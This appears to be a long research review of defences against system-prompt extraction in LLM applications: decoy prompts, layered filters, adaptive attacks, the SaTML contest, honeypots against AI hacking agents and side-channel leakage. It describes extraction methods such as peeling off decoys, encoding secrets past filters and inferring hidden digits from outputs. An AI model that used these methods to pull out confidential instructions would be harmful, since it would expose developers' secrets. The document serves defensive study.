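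Soosahabi and Namsani didn't study how misdirection affects honest users, and they accept that a chatbot sometimes needs to refuse clearly. They suggest that misdirection may suit systems in which only software sees the answer. Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct left two models' scores on an instruction-following test unchanged. But that test consists of harmless tasks that a model would rarely refuse, so the unchanged scores are weak evidence of how ProAct affects people whose legitimate questions get refused.

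A defender can also improve the refusal itself. Man and colleagues trained a guardrail's rules against an attacker who read every message, so the guardrail learned which explanations help the user without helping the attacker. In the rent example, the guardrail replies that the user asked to change the amount but not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the reply gives the attacker no condition to fake. With these rules, attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time, about as often as with a silent guardrail, and the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed under attack was 9.8 percentage points higher.

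## Can an attacker tell a decoy prompt from the real one?

A decoy prompt is a false system prompt that looks like a successful leak. The defender hopes that the attacker will accept it and stop there. The defence works only if the attacker believes the decoy or can't easily find out that it is false.

### Serving the decoy

A developer can always keep the decoy in the model's context beside the real prompt and tell the model to give the decoy to anyone who asks for its instructions. This needs no detector and works through an API. But the model still receives the real prompt with every query, so an attacker who suspects a decoy can ask what else the context contains.

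The alternative is to replace the real prompt with the decoy only when a detector flags a query. The model then answers without the real instructions, so no wording of the query can extract them. *PromptKeeper* describes a similar swap, but its dummy prompt isn't meant to convince an attacker that it's real.

The developer also has to decide how long the swap lasts. If it covers only the flagged query, the assistant answers the next innocent-looking question using the real prompt. If it covers the rest of the session, the attacker talks to an assistant that follows the decoy.

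### Three checks on a shop assistant

Suppose an online furniture shop has a customer-service assistant with the following real and false prompts. The example is invented.

| Subject | Real prompt | Decoy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Support assistant for a furniture shop | The same |
| Damaged items worth up to €60 | Refund without a photo | Refund only after seeing a photo |
| Customers about to cancel a large order | Offer 12% off | No mention |

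The easiest way for an attacker to check whether an extracted prompt is genuine is to ask for it again in a new chat. If the model has to invent a false prompt each time, the details will probably change, with a photo required in one answer and a receipt in the next, and the attacker can tell that the prompt is fake. This check doesn't expose a decoy that the developer wrote in advance, because the model has a fixed text to copy and its answers agree.

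The attacker can also ask in another way, for example by requesting a summary or asking whether a broken lamp needs a photo. The lamp question sounds like an ordinary customer's, so the detector may let it through to the real prompt, and the assistant then answers that no photo is necessary, contradicting the decoy. Suppose the attacker asks ten differently worded questions and the detector is equally likely to catch each one, independently of the others. With a recall of 95%, there is a 40% chance that at least one question reaches the real prompt. With a recall of 69%, the figure for AdvGuard's single-query classifier in its worst test, the chance is 98%. Keeping the decoy in place for the rest of the session prevents such contradictions there, but the attacker can open another session.

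Even then, an attacker can't tell from a contradiction which answer is false. If nine answers come from the decoy and one from the real prompt, an attacker who goes with the majority keeps the decoy. An automated attacker might not notice the contradiction, since two prompts for the same shop could well score above JustAsk's 0.7 threshold despite their different refund rules.

An attacker is much more likely to spot a decoy by comparing the extracted text with the assistant's behaviour. The attacker starts a new session as an ordinary customer, reports a chipped lamp worth €40 and gets a refund without a photo, which exposes the decoy and reveals the real rule. If this test requires a genuine order, the attacker can instead give the extracted text to a similar public model, send both assistants the same customer questions and compare the answers. Some differences will come from the models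 themselves, so the results need some interpretation.

The attacker could also use output2prompt. Because it recovers the gist of a prompt rather than the details, it might expose a decoy written for the wrong kind of business, but probably not one with a false refund rule.

The 12% discount is safer because an attacker would have to think of threatening to cancel a large order, and nothing in the decoy suggests it. If the decoy included a false version of the discount rule, the attacker would know what to test. A decoy is therefore hardest to expose when it is accurate about everything customers can observe and omits the rest. In this example, it would have to include the real refund rule. That gives away little, because ordinary use reveals the rule anyway, but it means a decoy can protect only the prompt's original wording and the rules that rarely apply.

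An attacker who can recognise the decoy learns as much from it as from a refusal. It shows that the detector flagged the query, and the attacker can then look for wording that produces something else.

### How much agreement is worth

The main argument for decoys is that attackers rarely have the true prompt to compare against and often rely on agreement between answers, as JustAsk does. Researchers have the same problem. In the field study by Yang and colleagues, a decoy that stayed the same across attempts could have passed as a leak unless the developer was available to correct the mistake. The study gives no evidence that many developers were using decoys, but its procedure couldn't have ruled this out.

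How far an attacker should trust agreement depends on how common decoys are. Let δ be the share of apparently successful extractions that return a decoy, a the chance that a genuine leak gives consistent answers, and b the chance that a decoy does. Then

P(genuine | consistent) = (1 − δ)a / [(1 − δ)a + δb]

For example, if a = 0.9, b = 1 and one extraction in 100 returns a decoy, a consistent answer is genuine about 99% of the time. The attacker then has good reason to believe it, which helps the few developers who use decoys. If half of extractions return decoys, the figure falls to 47%. Attackers would then stop relying on agreement and check the assistant's behaviour instead, and decoys are weakest against that test.

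### The few direct tests

There is very little direct evidence on decoy prompts. Li and colleagues' November 2026 list of existing defences against extraction includes prompt hardening, filters, fine-tuning, obfuscation and vectors, but not decoys. The closest tests are one entry in a benchmark and a contest over short secrets. Both kept the decoy beside the real text instead of adding it only when a detector was triggered.

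LeakBench includes a "fake prompt" defence, which gives the model a false instruction. In Yang and colleagues' example, the instruction tells the model that it is a superhero who wants to save the world. Across the three models, leakage ratings averaged 5.65 out of 10 with the fake prompt and 5.60 with randomly inserted irrelevant tokens, so the fake prompt apparently offered no more protection.

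This is a poor test of deception, though. A superhero doesn't belong in a task-oriented assistant's prompt, so an attacker would be unlikely to mistake the instruction for the whole prompt. The ratings also measure how much of the real prompt leaked, not whether anyone believed the false one. They do show that a model given both texts often reveals the real one.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest held at a conference on machine learning security. Each team protected a six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, then tried to extract other teams' secrets. All three winning defences used decoy secrets. One team labelled a decoy as the "first secret", expecting attackers to ask for whichever secret came first. Another told the model that a new string had replaced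 the old one. The third listed five false secrets, several of them introduced as corrections of earlier ones.

One of the winning attack teams noticed that some incorrect secrets stayed the same however it asked and whatever transformation it requested, and concluded that they were probably planted. It extracted the decoys one by one, telling the model to ignore them, until the real secret appeared. Another winning team used the same method. JustAsk treats an unchanging answer as a sign of truth. These attackers drew the opposite conclusion because they expected decoys, and both conclusions are reasonable in their setting.

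The contest also gave attackers help they wouldn't have against a commercial chatbot. They could submit up to ten guesses per defence and learn whether each was right. Before the scored round, they practised against randomly chosen secrets while each defence's decoys stayed the same, which may have made the decoys stand out. Some defences reacted differently when an answer contained the exact secret, so attackers could confirm a guess without submitting it. The team with the "first secret" partly avoided this problem by making its output filter remove decoys as well as the real secret.

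These defences also used filters, so their success doesn't show how much the decoys contributed. The "first secret" team concluded that decoys are not robust but might be less brittle than rules aimed at particular attacks. A full system prompt might be easier to fake than a password, because an attacker can't submit it somewhere to check whether it's real. But it also contains many more statements that the attacker can compare with the assistant's behaviour.

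### Lying to someone who knows part of the truth

An attacker who has used the assistant already knows some of its rules. *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested deception under a similar condition, with private facts about people instead of system prompts. In one scenario, the defending model is given an employee's division, department and team. The attacking model is given only the division and tries to get the rest. Both are given the company's structure, so a false answer that names a department from another division would look suspicious. The defender isn't told which facts the attacker has.

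The attacker starts with a trust score of 5 and lowers the score when an answer is evasive or contradicts information the attacker already has. If the score reaches zero, the attacker ends the conversation. The defender wins only if the attacker declares success while holding a false belief and has learned nothing new that is true.

In the hard scenarios, where the attacker had partial knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro fooled the attacker 34% of the time and GPT-5.4 27%, even with instructions to reason about the attacker's beliefs. Gemini's estimates of what the attacker already knew were correct less than half the time. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a much smaller model, Qwen3-14B, from 13% to about 42% when the researchers rewarded it both for fooling the attacker and for working out what the attacker knew. The failed attempts include accidental leaks as well as lies that the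 attacker saw through.

Unlike these defenders, a prepared decoy can't contradict itself from one answer to the next. But it is fixed before the conversation starts, so it can't adapt to what the attacker knows. If the attacker has already received a refund without a photo, the furniture shop's decoy fails immediately, while a model that asked a few questions first might have adjusted its answer.

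### An analogy from network security

Network defenders have much more experience with deception. They use honeypots, which are fake computers or services that attract intruders, and researchers have now tested these against AI hacking agents. Honeypots are only an analogy for decoy prompts, since an intruder can probe a fake machine in many ways that a chat doesn't allow.

Agents that don't expect deception are often easy to mislead. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) report that false leads, planted credentials and traps that sent agents round in loops protected all 11 of their test machines.

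*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest counterpart to a decoy served after detection. Its system plants false pages and credentials in a web application. When a visitor uses one, or attacks a part of the site that the defender marked as risky, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. On 40 tasks with critical security flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 real applications without the defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used, compromised 20 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the 40 runs with the defence were valid.

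In about half of its runs against the deceptive defences, ARTEX successfully attacked a copy of the application instead of the real one. The copy behaved like the real application, so testing it wouldn't have exposed the switch. ARTEX also reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, despite instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. In five of those reports, it correctly labelled another item as a decoy.

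The system has two weaknesses that a decoy prompt would share. Requests that arrive before the router identifies the attacker still reach the real application, and in a normal deployment the router would have to identify the attacker again if they switched to a new identity.

Agents are far better at spotting honeypots when they know what to look for. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, ran the same hacking agent with two different prompts against widely used open-source honeypots. The first prompt left the agent to interpret the raw evidence, and the second added known signs of these honeypots and a rule for classifying them. Correct identification rose from 19% to 97% across three language models, and the agent wrongly called a real service a honeypot 0.7% of the time.

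That rise overstates what a general warning would achieve, because the agent was given something close to the answers. The test also included only one kind of genuine service, SSH, which people use to log in to remote machines. The other services were either honeypots or absent, so an agent that called all of them honeypots would have scored perfectly. For the SSH honeypots alone, the rise was from 68% to 98%, based on the published counts. The extra information still made a large difference, but the agents often recognised the trap without it.

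The clues the agents found on their own resemble the checks on the furniture shop. One agent noticed that a login accepted nonsensical usernames, and another noticed that a service gave the same reply to every input. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, also lists default data and a lack of "lived-in content" as giveaways. A decoy prompt written for one shop has no published list of signs, but attackers could compile one if thousands of developers took their decoys from the same template.

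Deception can be useful even after the attacker suspects it. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study of 130 professional security testers, who made less progress when told that decoys might be present, even if they couldn't reliably identify them. Soosahabi and Namsani expect similar doubt to deter automated attacks on language models. An attacker who stays engaged also gives the defender more to study. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that specially designed honeypots could identify which of 15 language models was behind an attack about 90% of the time.

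### Misleading with true statements

A decoy can be factually correct. *Let Them Steal* describes a "knowledge honeypot" against people who copy a model by training their own on its answers. When a session looks suspicious, the system adds a phrase to its normal answer that mentions an obscure related topic, such as an obsolete medical theory. The attacker's program asks about that topic, and the answer leads it to more topics of the same kind. The answers are all accurate, but training on them does almost nothing to improve the copy, so the program wastes its limited queries. An ordinary user who triggers the detector still gets an accurate answer, with an odd aside.

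The method lowered the copy's agreement with the original model by only 6.2% on average, without reducing accuracy for legitimate users. It also depends on attackers basing each question on the previous answer.

For prompt extraction, a comparable decoy would contain real but harmless instructions, such as the shop assistant's role and tone. It wouldn't give anyone false information about refunds, but it would still mislead an attacker who took it for the complete prompt. It would protect only what the developer left out of it.

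### What the deception costs

Like other misleading answers, a decoy can harm honest users whom the detector flags by mistake. A customer of the furniture shop might be wrongly told that a claim needs a photo and give up on a valid one. Swapping the prompt for the rest of the session makes this worse, because one false alarm then affects every later answer. The remedy is to keep every rule that customers rely on identical in both prompts, which also makes the decoy hard to expose.

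Decoys can also conflict with a commitment to honesty. Of the prompts that Zheng and colleagues analysed, 89% mentioned honesty. Some of that text may reflect the models' training instead of a hidden prompt, but it still shows how widely developers want their models to be honest. In the SaTML contest, the organisers used standard text to ask for an honest assistant that doesn't share false information, but in the same prompt the winning teams told the model to present a false secret as the real one.

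If the prompts are swapped outside the model, the model accurately repeats the only instructions it has, and the developer deceives the user. This may avoid giving the model conflicting instructions, but the user still receives false text. A developer who promises users honest answers can refuse to share the prompt without breaking that promise, but would find a fabricated prompt much harder to defend if the fabrication became public.

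Writing a decoy needn't be expensive. Roh and colleagues had language models study each web application and plan its traps, which typically cost $2.00–2.40 and took 7–16 minutes. Keeping a decoy believable takes longer. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) describes a fake command line run by a language model, and concludes from early failures that the chat history isn't enough to keep track of the imaginary machine's state, so separate software must do it. A static decoy prompt needs less upkeep, but it must be updated whenever the assistant's visible behaviour changes. If the shop raises its limit for refunds without a photo from €60 to €80 and nobody updates the decoy, a customer can expose it by getting a refund for a €70 lamp without sending a photo.

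Network defenders often neglect to update their decoys. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide study of 7,605 honeypots in which 27% had gone 31 months without an update. A developer could automatically generate a new decoy whenever the real prompt changes, but someone would still have to decide which rules customers can observe and which ones the decoy should leave out.

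## What happens when defences are combined and the attacker adapts?

A developer can combine a ban, a detector, an output filter and a decoy, so that an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them. Security engineers call this defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and sets out the arithmetic behind the advice.

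### What a layer is worth

If layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, an attack gets past all of them with probability

∏ᵢ mᵢ

Three defences that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. That is much better than any one of them alone, but it doesn't stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, 693 attempts give about a 50% chance of at least one success, because 0.999⁶⁹³ ≈ 0.5. At the price Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito paid in 2023, those attempts would cost less than $7.

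The layers may also fail together. Suppose a ban, a query classifier and an output filter all work badly in the same language, and requests in that language make up the 10% that each misses. The joint miss rate is then 10%, no better than with one layer. An attacker who picks requests at random has better than even odds of success after seven attempts, and one who knows the weak language needs only one. At the other extreme, the three layers could miss completely different attacks and let nothing through. The developer can therefore infer from the separate miss rates only that the joint rate is between 0 and 10%.

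For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures on the same queries. If each layer misses 10% of queries, both miss 1% when ρ = 0, 4.6% when ρ = 0.4 and 10% when ρ = 1.

Two checks can miss many of the same actions. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, 2026, not the Yang of the field study) tested checks on 560 actions that an AI agent should not have been allowed to take. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. A judge combined with a set of fixed rules missed 1.3%, about what independence predicts. Two layers that work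 differently are therefore probably more useful than two that make the same kind of judgement, although nobody in this test was trying to get past both.

Adding layers also increases false alarms, since any one layer can block a harmless query. If three detectors each wrongly flag 3.4% of harmless queries, and do so independently, together they will block 9.9% of them. Independence thus improves security but makes the application more annoying to use. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven jailbreak defences and tested them on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Based on the defences' separate results, the combination would have been expected to refuse 60% of these requests, but it refused 83%. It was also less secure than the separate results suggested.

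Adding a defence sometimes makes leaks more likely. In *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (2024), marking off text with XML tags raised the attackers' success rate slightly. Adding worked examples to the prompt also raised it, apparently because the examples leaked. With all the study's defences combined, attackers had an overall success rate of 5.3% on commercial models such as GPT-4, but about 60% on open models when they sent a second message.

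### Five weak layers and a filter

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of layered defences against extraction. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells AI testing. They put three secrets, including an authentication token, in a system prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking program then sent ten queries per round for up to 500 rounds, revising its most successful queries each time. The table shows when each defence first allowed a near-complete leak (a score of at least 0.9 out of 1).

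| Defence | Round of first near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| Checks on the user's query | 39 |
| Ban on revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Instruction that the system prompt outranks the user | 247 |
| Sandwich of safety rules | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All six combined | None in 500 |

A shorter test would have made the sandwich look much safer. After 25 rounds, the worst leak had scored 0.05, meaning it revealed a fragment of the instructions but no secrets. By round 277, the worst leak had scored 0.95.

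Deep and colleagues also tested the combination without its output filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but none scored above 0.10, and leaking a single secret would have scored 0.30. Five defences that had each failed alone therefore protected all three secrets when combined. This is good evidence for combining defences, although it comes from one model and one attacking program.

The output filter's perfect record is less informative, because the filter and the scoring program both looked for exact matches with text from the system prompt. An encoded or reworded secret would have passed the filter and been scored as no leak, a limitation that Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The attacking program also used this score to choose which queries to develop, so it was not rewarded for finding an encoding that got past the filter. The 2023 attack with altered answers shows what an attacker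 can do by looking for one.

### The 2024 contest

People had already attacked layered defences two years earlier, in the SaTML capture-the-flag contest. Each defending team could protect its six-character secret with instructions in the system prompt, a filter written in code and a filter run by a language model. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, 39 teams submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted the 44 that left the model useful for other tasks. Attackers extracted the secret in 5,461 (4%) of their 137,063 conversations with these defences, and they broke every defence at least once.

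The 4% figure makes the defences look stronger than they were, because teams could attack the same defence repeatedly. The published data contain 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence, and the team eventually got the secret in 610 (51%). The average pairing lasted about 116 conversations, including the practice rounds. If every conversation had independently had a 4% chance of success, 99% of the pairings would have ended in success. Successes were evidently concentrated among the weaker defences or the better attackers, so some defences withstood some attackers for far longer than the average suggests.

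Attackers succeeded more often in longer conversations. Based on the published percentages, they won about 3% of conversations with a single message and nearly 10% of those with four or more. Some of that difference may arise because people continue conversations that are going well.

The organisers ranked defences by how few teams broke them. Besides their decoys, all three winners had a code filter that removed the real secret and simple variations of it. Two also changed the capitalisation of every answer. An attacker who learned six letters but not their capitalisation would have faced 64 possibilities with only ten guesses. The model-based filter had a minor role. One team used it only to restore normal capitalisation, another didn't rely on it much because adaptive attackers could get past it, and the third left it out. The winners combined different mechanisms rather than relying on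 a second model to judge the first, which fits Chenglin Yang's later measurements. Nobody tested the defences with one mechanism removed, so we don't know how much each contributed.

The attackers' main advantage was being able to guess which defences they faced. Many assumed that other teams had built defences like their own, and they were usually right. Two of the three teams that won prizes for defence also won prizes for attack. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the most successful attackers worked out exactly how a defence operated before beating it.

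### When attackers adapt to published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. Earlier reports had put attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team included researchers from universities, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Carlini also worked on the 2023 extraction study.

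The 12 defences included protective prompts, models trained to resist known attacks, separate detectors and checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker. Two of the protective prompts, one of them a sandwich prompt, had kept the success rate of a standard collection of injection attacks as low as 1%, but adapted attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Among the detectors, PromptGuard, which Nayan and colleagues compared with AdvGuard, failed in over 90% of cases, and the most resistant one failed in 71%.

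Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks continued to work against several detectors combined, though they give no success rate for the combinations. They still consider detectors worth having, because detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

Knowing how a defence works can make an attack more successful. A defence called MELON runs an AI agent a second time under a hidden instruction and compares its actions in the two runs. An automated attack already succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON, and this rose to 95% when the attack used information about how MELON worked.

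Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Together, the participants beat every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search beat 69% of them.

Nasr and colleagues conclude from these results that a defence's inventors should first try to break it themselves, then explain how it works and make it easy for others to test. A fixed collection of old attacks is a poor test, particularly if the inventors used similar attacks to build the defence. A failed automated attack doesn't prove much either, since the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They also warn against relying on automated judges to count successes, and checked their own by hand.

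### How much of this applies to extraction

None of those 12 tests measured prompt extraction, so their percentages don't carry over. But the two fields share some defences, and the sandwich defence shows a similar pattern in both. It stopped nearly all of the fixed extraction queries used by Das and colleagues on four of five models. Nayan and colleagues tested it against PLeak and LeakAgent, which both revised their queries in response to earlier answers. These attacks obtained exact copies of the prompt 22% to 93% of the time, depending on the attack and the model. The two studies used different models and definitions of success, so adaptation may explain only part of the gap.

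Prompt extraction is in some respects harder for an attacker than jailbreaking or prompt injection. The defender knows exactly which text to protect and can compare every answer with it, whereas a jailbreak filter has to recognise harmful content of any kind. The attacker also gets less feedback. Someone who injects a command to send an email can see whether the email was sent, but Yang and colleagues point out that an extraction attacker has no direct sign of success. When Nasr and colleagues tested detectors, they gave the automated attack the detector's confidence score, which a chatbot's user would never see.

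In other respects, extraction is easier than jailbreaking, because a system prompt can leak in fragments that the attacker puts together later, whereas a jailbreak usually has to produce one complete harmful answer. Attacks such as output2prompt don't need a suspicious query. On balance, the results of Nasr and colleagues are good reason to distrust a low leak rate measured with old queries, but they don't show what the rate would be against a better attacker.

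### Three tests of a defence

A fixed attack sends queries written in advance and doesn't change them in response to the application's answers. A reactive attack revises its queries based on those answers, but starts with no special knowledge of the defence. A defence-aware attack uses knowledge of how the defence works, and can also be fixed. For example, the altered-answer queries of 2023 were written in advance to get past a word-matching filter.

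AREA, the defence that redirects a model's attention to the ban, has undergone all three tests. For the defence-aware test, Yang and colleagues wrote four kinds of query aimed at its likely weaknesses, such as long passages meant to distract the model from the ban. Leakage ratings stayed between 1.00 and 1.34 out of 10, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence. They also had an attacking program refine its queries on system prompts it could see, then sent the best ones to applications whose prompts it couldn't. AREA leaked much less than an undefended model there too. These results are encouraging, but the same people designed AREA and the attacks.

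The next table places the main extraction defences on this scale. A dash means that the studies behind the other entries did not include that test.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Reactive attacks | Defence-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the prompt | 0% success on GPT-4, up to 75% on Gemma-2 | JustAsk's similarity score fell by only 6% | – |
| Sandwich | 0–6% success on four of five models | Exact copies 22–93% of the time | – |
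| Word-matching output filter | 0% success on three models | Exact copies 0–19% of the time | Up to 72% of prompts recovered |
| PromptKeeper | Leakage near the baseline in its own test, higher in LeakBench | Exact copies at most 1% of the time | Guessing attack beat a version that returned blanks |
| Prompt obfuscation | Very low leakage ratings | Exact copies at most 4% of the time | Attempts to reverse it recovered isolated words |
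| AREA | Low leakage ratings | Slight rise over 100 rounds | Low ratings for four kinds of query |
| AdvGuard | 91–100% of queries caught | Exact copies at most 1% of the time | – |
| Blocking after three flags | – | Would have stopped 75% of successful Gandalf sessions | – |
| Decoys | No better than random text in LeakBench | Used by all three SaTML winners | Attackers who expected decoys got the real secret |

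The entries come from different models and measures, so the table shows how hard each defence has been tested, not which is best. PromptKeeper, AREA and prompt obfuscation have faced defence-aware attacks only from their own inventors. The row for a ban still has a gap, because Li and colleagues say that none of the attacks they ran against one was designed to get past a defence. Soosahabi and Namsani's defence-aware version of PAIR is a useful test of misleading answers in general, but it concerned jailbreaking rather than prompt extraction. The SaTML contest comes closest to a defence-aware test of a full set of combined defences, since attackers could practise until they understood the defences.

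### Do real attackers have these advantages?

Defenders can reply that the hardest tests assume an unrealistic attacker. Nasr and colleagues allow a large amount of computing power because they are testing whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. Someone who wants a hotel chatbot's prompt may have only an afternoon and an ordinary account, and may not know which defences the hotel uses. That person also can't check a result against the true prompt, and the program attacking AREA did much worse when it couldn't do so. In nearly half of the SaTML pairings, the attacking team never got the secret, even though the contest provided practice rounds and a way to check guesses.

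The weaker part of this reply is its assumption that the attacker has a small budget. The sandwich defence in Deep and colleagues' test held for 277 rounds, or about 2,770 queries, which would have cost less than $28 at the 2023 price. Programs such as JustAsk also do most of the attacker's work. The attacker is probably limited more by how many answers they can check, and the case for misleading answers depends on that limit.

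Not knowing how a defence works is a real obstacle for an attacker, but it may not last. Most developers use published defences or buy a product, so an attacker can set up their own copy and practise on it without risking an account. The SaTML teams guessed their opponents' methods without any inside information. Once one person works out an attack, others can copy it, as the public collections of queries used in the field study show. For reasons like these, security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

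A developer can rely more safely on limits that the application enforces. If the application closes a session after three flags and new accounts are hard to open, testers can limit an attacker who knows the defences to one account and three flags, and measure how often the prompt still leaks.

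## Is it worth delaying a leak that cannot be ruled out?

No combination of defences rules out a leak, so developers have to decide how much effort to put into keeping prompts secret. One view is that they should make no effort and write every system prompt as if the public will read it.

### The case for treating prompts as public

A developer who notices a leak can replace the prompt but can't take back the leaked text. An attacker needs only one success and can then pass the text to anyone. People maintain public collections of extracted prompts, and OWASP links to some of them from its page on prompt leakage. *How to use*, a guide to one collection, lists prompts from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI products, with old versions stored next to current ones.

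No published defence guarantees that a prompt will stay secret, so it makes sense to plan for a leak. Zheng and colleagues go further, concluding from their work on JustAsk that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology". Their experiments don't prove this, since some of the 41 models may have had no hidden prompt to protect. They still call for automated defences that can keep up with automated attacks.

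OWASP gives similar advice for a different reason. It sees the real risk in flaws that existed before the leak, not in the disclosure of the prompt. If someone extracts a database password from a prompt and uses it, the developer's mistake was to put the password there. Someone might also learn from the prompt that administrators may edit customer records, then persuade the chatbot to treat them as an administrator. That works only because the developer let a language model decide who is an administrator.

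In its new edition, released in August, OWASP (2026) tells developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit what the model can do when that happens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

### Keeping secrets where the model can't see them

A hotel chatbot can make bookings without knowing the key to the booking system. The model writes a request with the room and the dates, and the hotel's server adds the key before sending it on.

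A key left in the prompt can leak even if the model is told to protect it and always refuses to reveal it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then set them unrelated tasks and trained small language models to infer the number from the answers. This worked largely because the models tended to avoid the protected digits in other contexts. With the most effective tasks, the researchers recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus. Stricter instructions increased the leakage, from 5.4% of the digits recovered from Opus with a one-line ban to 64.3% with a long confidentiality policy.

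This method is unlikely to reveal a long access key, because the attacker has to know the key's length and accuracy falls as the secret gets longer. With eight digits, the best result was 41% of digits correct, compared with 10% for guessing. If the errors were independent, all eight digits would be right less than once in 1,000 attempts. But Fairoze and colleagues tried a more active attack that made an AI agent encode a US Social Security number in a feature of its output. Based on the published rates, this attack recovered all nine digits from Claude Opus 4.6 in about 74% of trials.

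A developer can't move everything out of the prompt, and moving a rule doesn't always hide it. Anthropic's guide to reducing leaks includes an example of a financial assistant with a secret formula for EBITDA, a measure of a company's earnings. A user enters revenue of $100 million, production costs of $40 million, overheads of $30 million and stock compensation of $5 million, and the assistant answers $35 million. Subtracting production costs and overheads from revenue gives $30 million, so the user can guess that the formula adds the stock compensation back. The developer could put the formula in a separate program, but the answer would reveal just as much.

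### What a month of secrecy is worth

The argument for delay is that a secret can be worth keeping for a while even if it eventually gets out. If a company replaces its prompt every month, a defence only has to make each version too hard to steal during the month it is in use.

Suppose a rival gains $20 for every day it has a copy of the current prompt. Each extraction attempt costs the rival $1, mainly for the two minutes someone spends checking the answer, and the application allows 20 attempts a day. The rival continues until an attempt succeeds or the developer replaces the prompt. If each attempt costs c and independently succeeds with probability p, and the rival has time for at most N attempts, then

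expected cost = c × [1 − (1 − p)^N] / p

The table compares this cost with the rival's expected gain, counted from the day after a successful attempt. N is 600 for a prompt that lasts 30 days and 7,300 for one that lasts a year. All figures are illustrative.

| Chance of success per attempt | Cost, 30-day prompt | Gain, 30-day prompt | Cost, one-year prompt | Gain, one-year prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
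| 10% | $10 | $577 | $10 | $7,277 |
| 1% | $100 | $490 | $100 | $7,190 |
| 0.1% | $451 | $144 | $999 | $6,291 |

Against a weak defence, replacing the prompt every month reduces the rival's profit, but the attack still pays. If a stronger defence cuts the chance of success to 0.1% per attempt, the rival can expect to lose about $300 on a prompt used for 30 days but make about $5,300 on one used for a year. The stronger defence therefore deters the rival only if the developer also keeps changing the prompt.

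This assumes that the rival has to start again with every new version. If a successful query exploits a lasting weakness in the model, it will probably work again next month for $1. The rival could then afford to spend far more on finding that query, because each later version would bring in almost $600. To prevent this, the developer would have to change the defence as well as the prompt.

A new version may also keep most of the old text. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, so outsiders can see how they change. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Claude Haiku 4.5 prompt dates from October 2025 and that Anthropic updated it the following January. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 now lists newer models such as Fable 5.2. An edit like that leaves the rest of an old copy accurate.

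Some changes are much larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Anthropic made the cut because its Fable 5 models work better with fewer instructions and examples. JustAsk extracted Claude Code's prompts in January 2026, months before those models came out, and much of that text is probably now obsolete. If other developers also find that newer models need less instruction, their prompts will contain less to steal.

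Old versions of a prompt can still be useful to a rival. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) links to a copy in a public collection of leaked prompts and argues that changes between versions reveal product design decisions. Willison compared the published versions and found a long new section against reproducing song lyrics, which had appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic.

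Comparisons like these are much easier with the exact text. A rival who has only a paraphrase of each version may not be able to tell whether a difference comes from the developer's edits or from how the model happened to describe its instructions. Limiting an attacker to a paraphrase can therefore protect some of a prompt's value.

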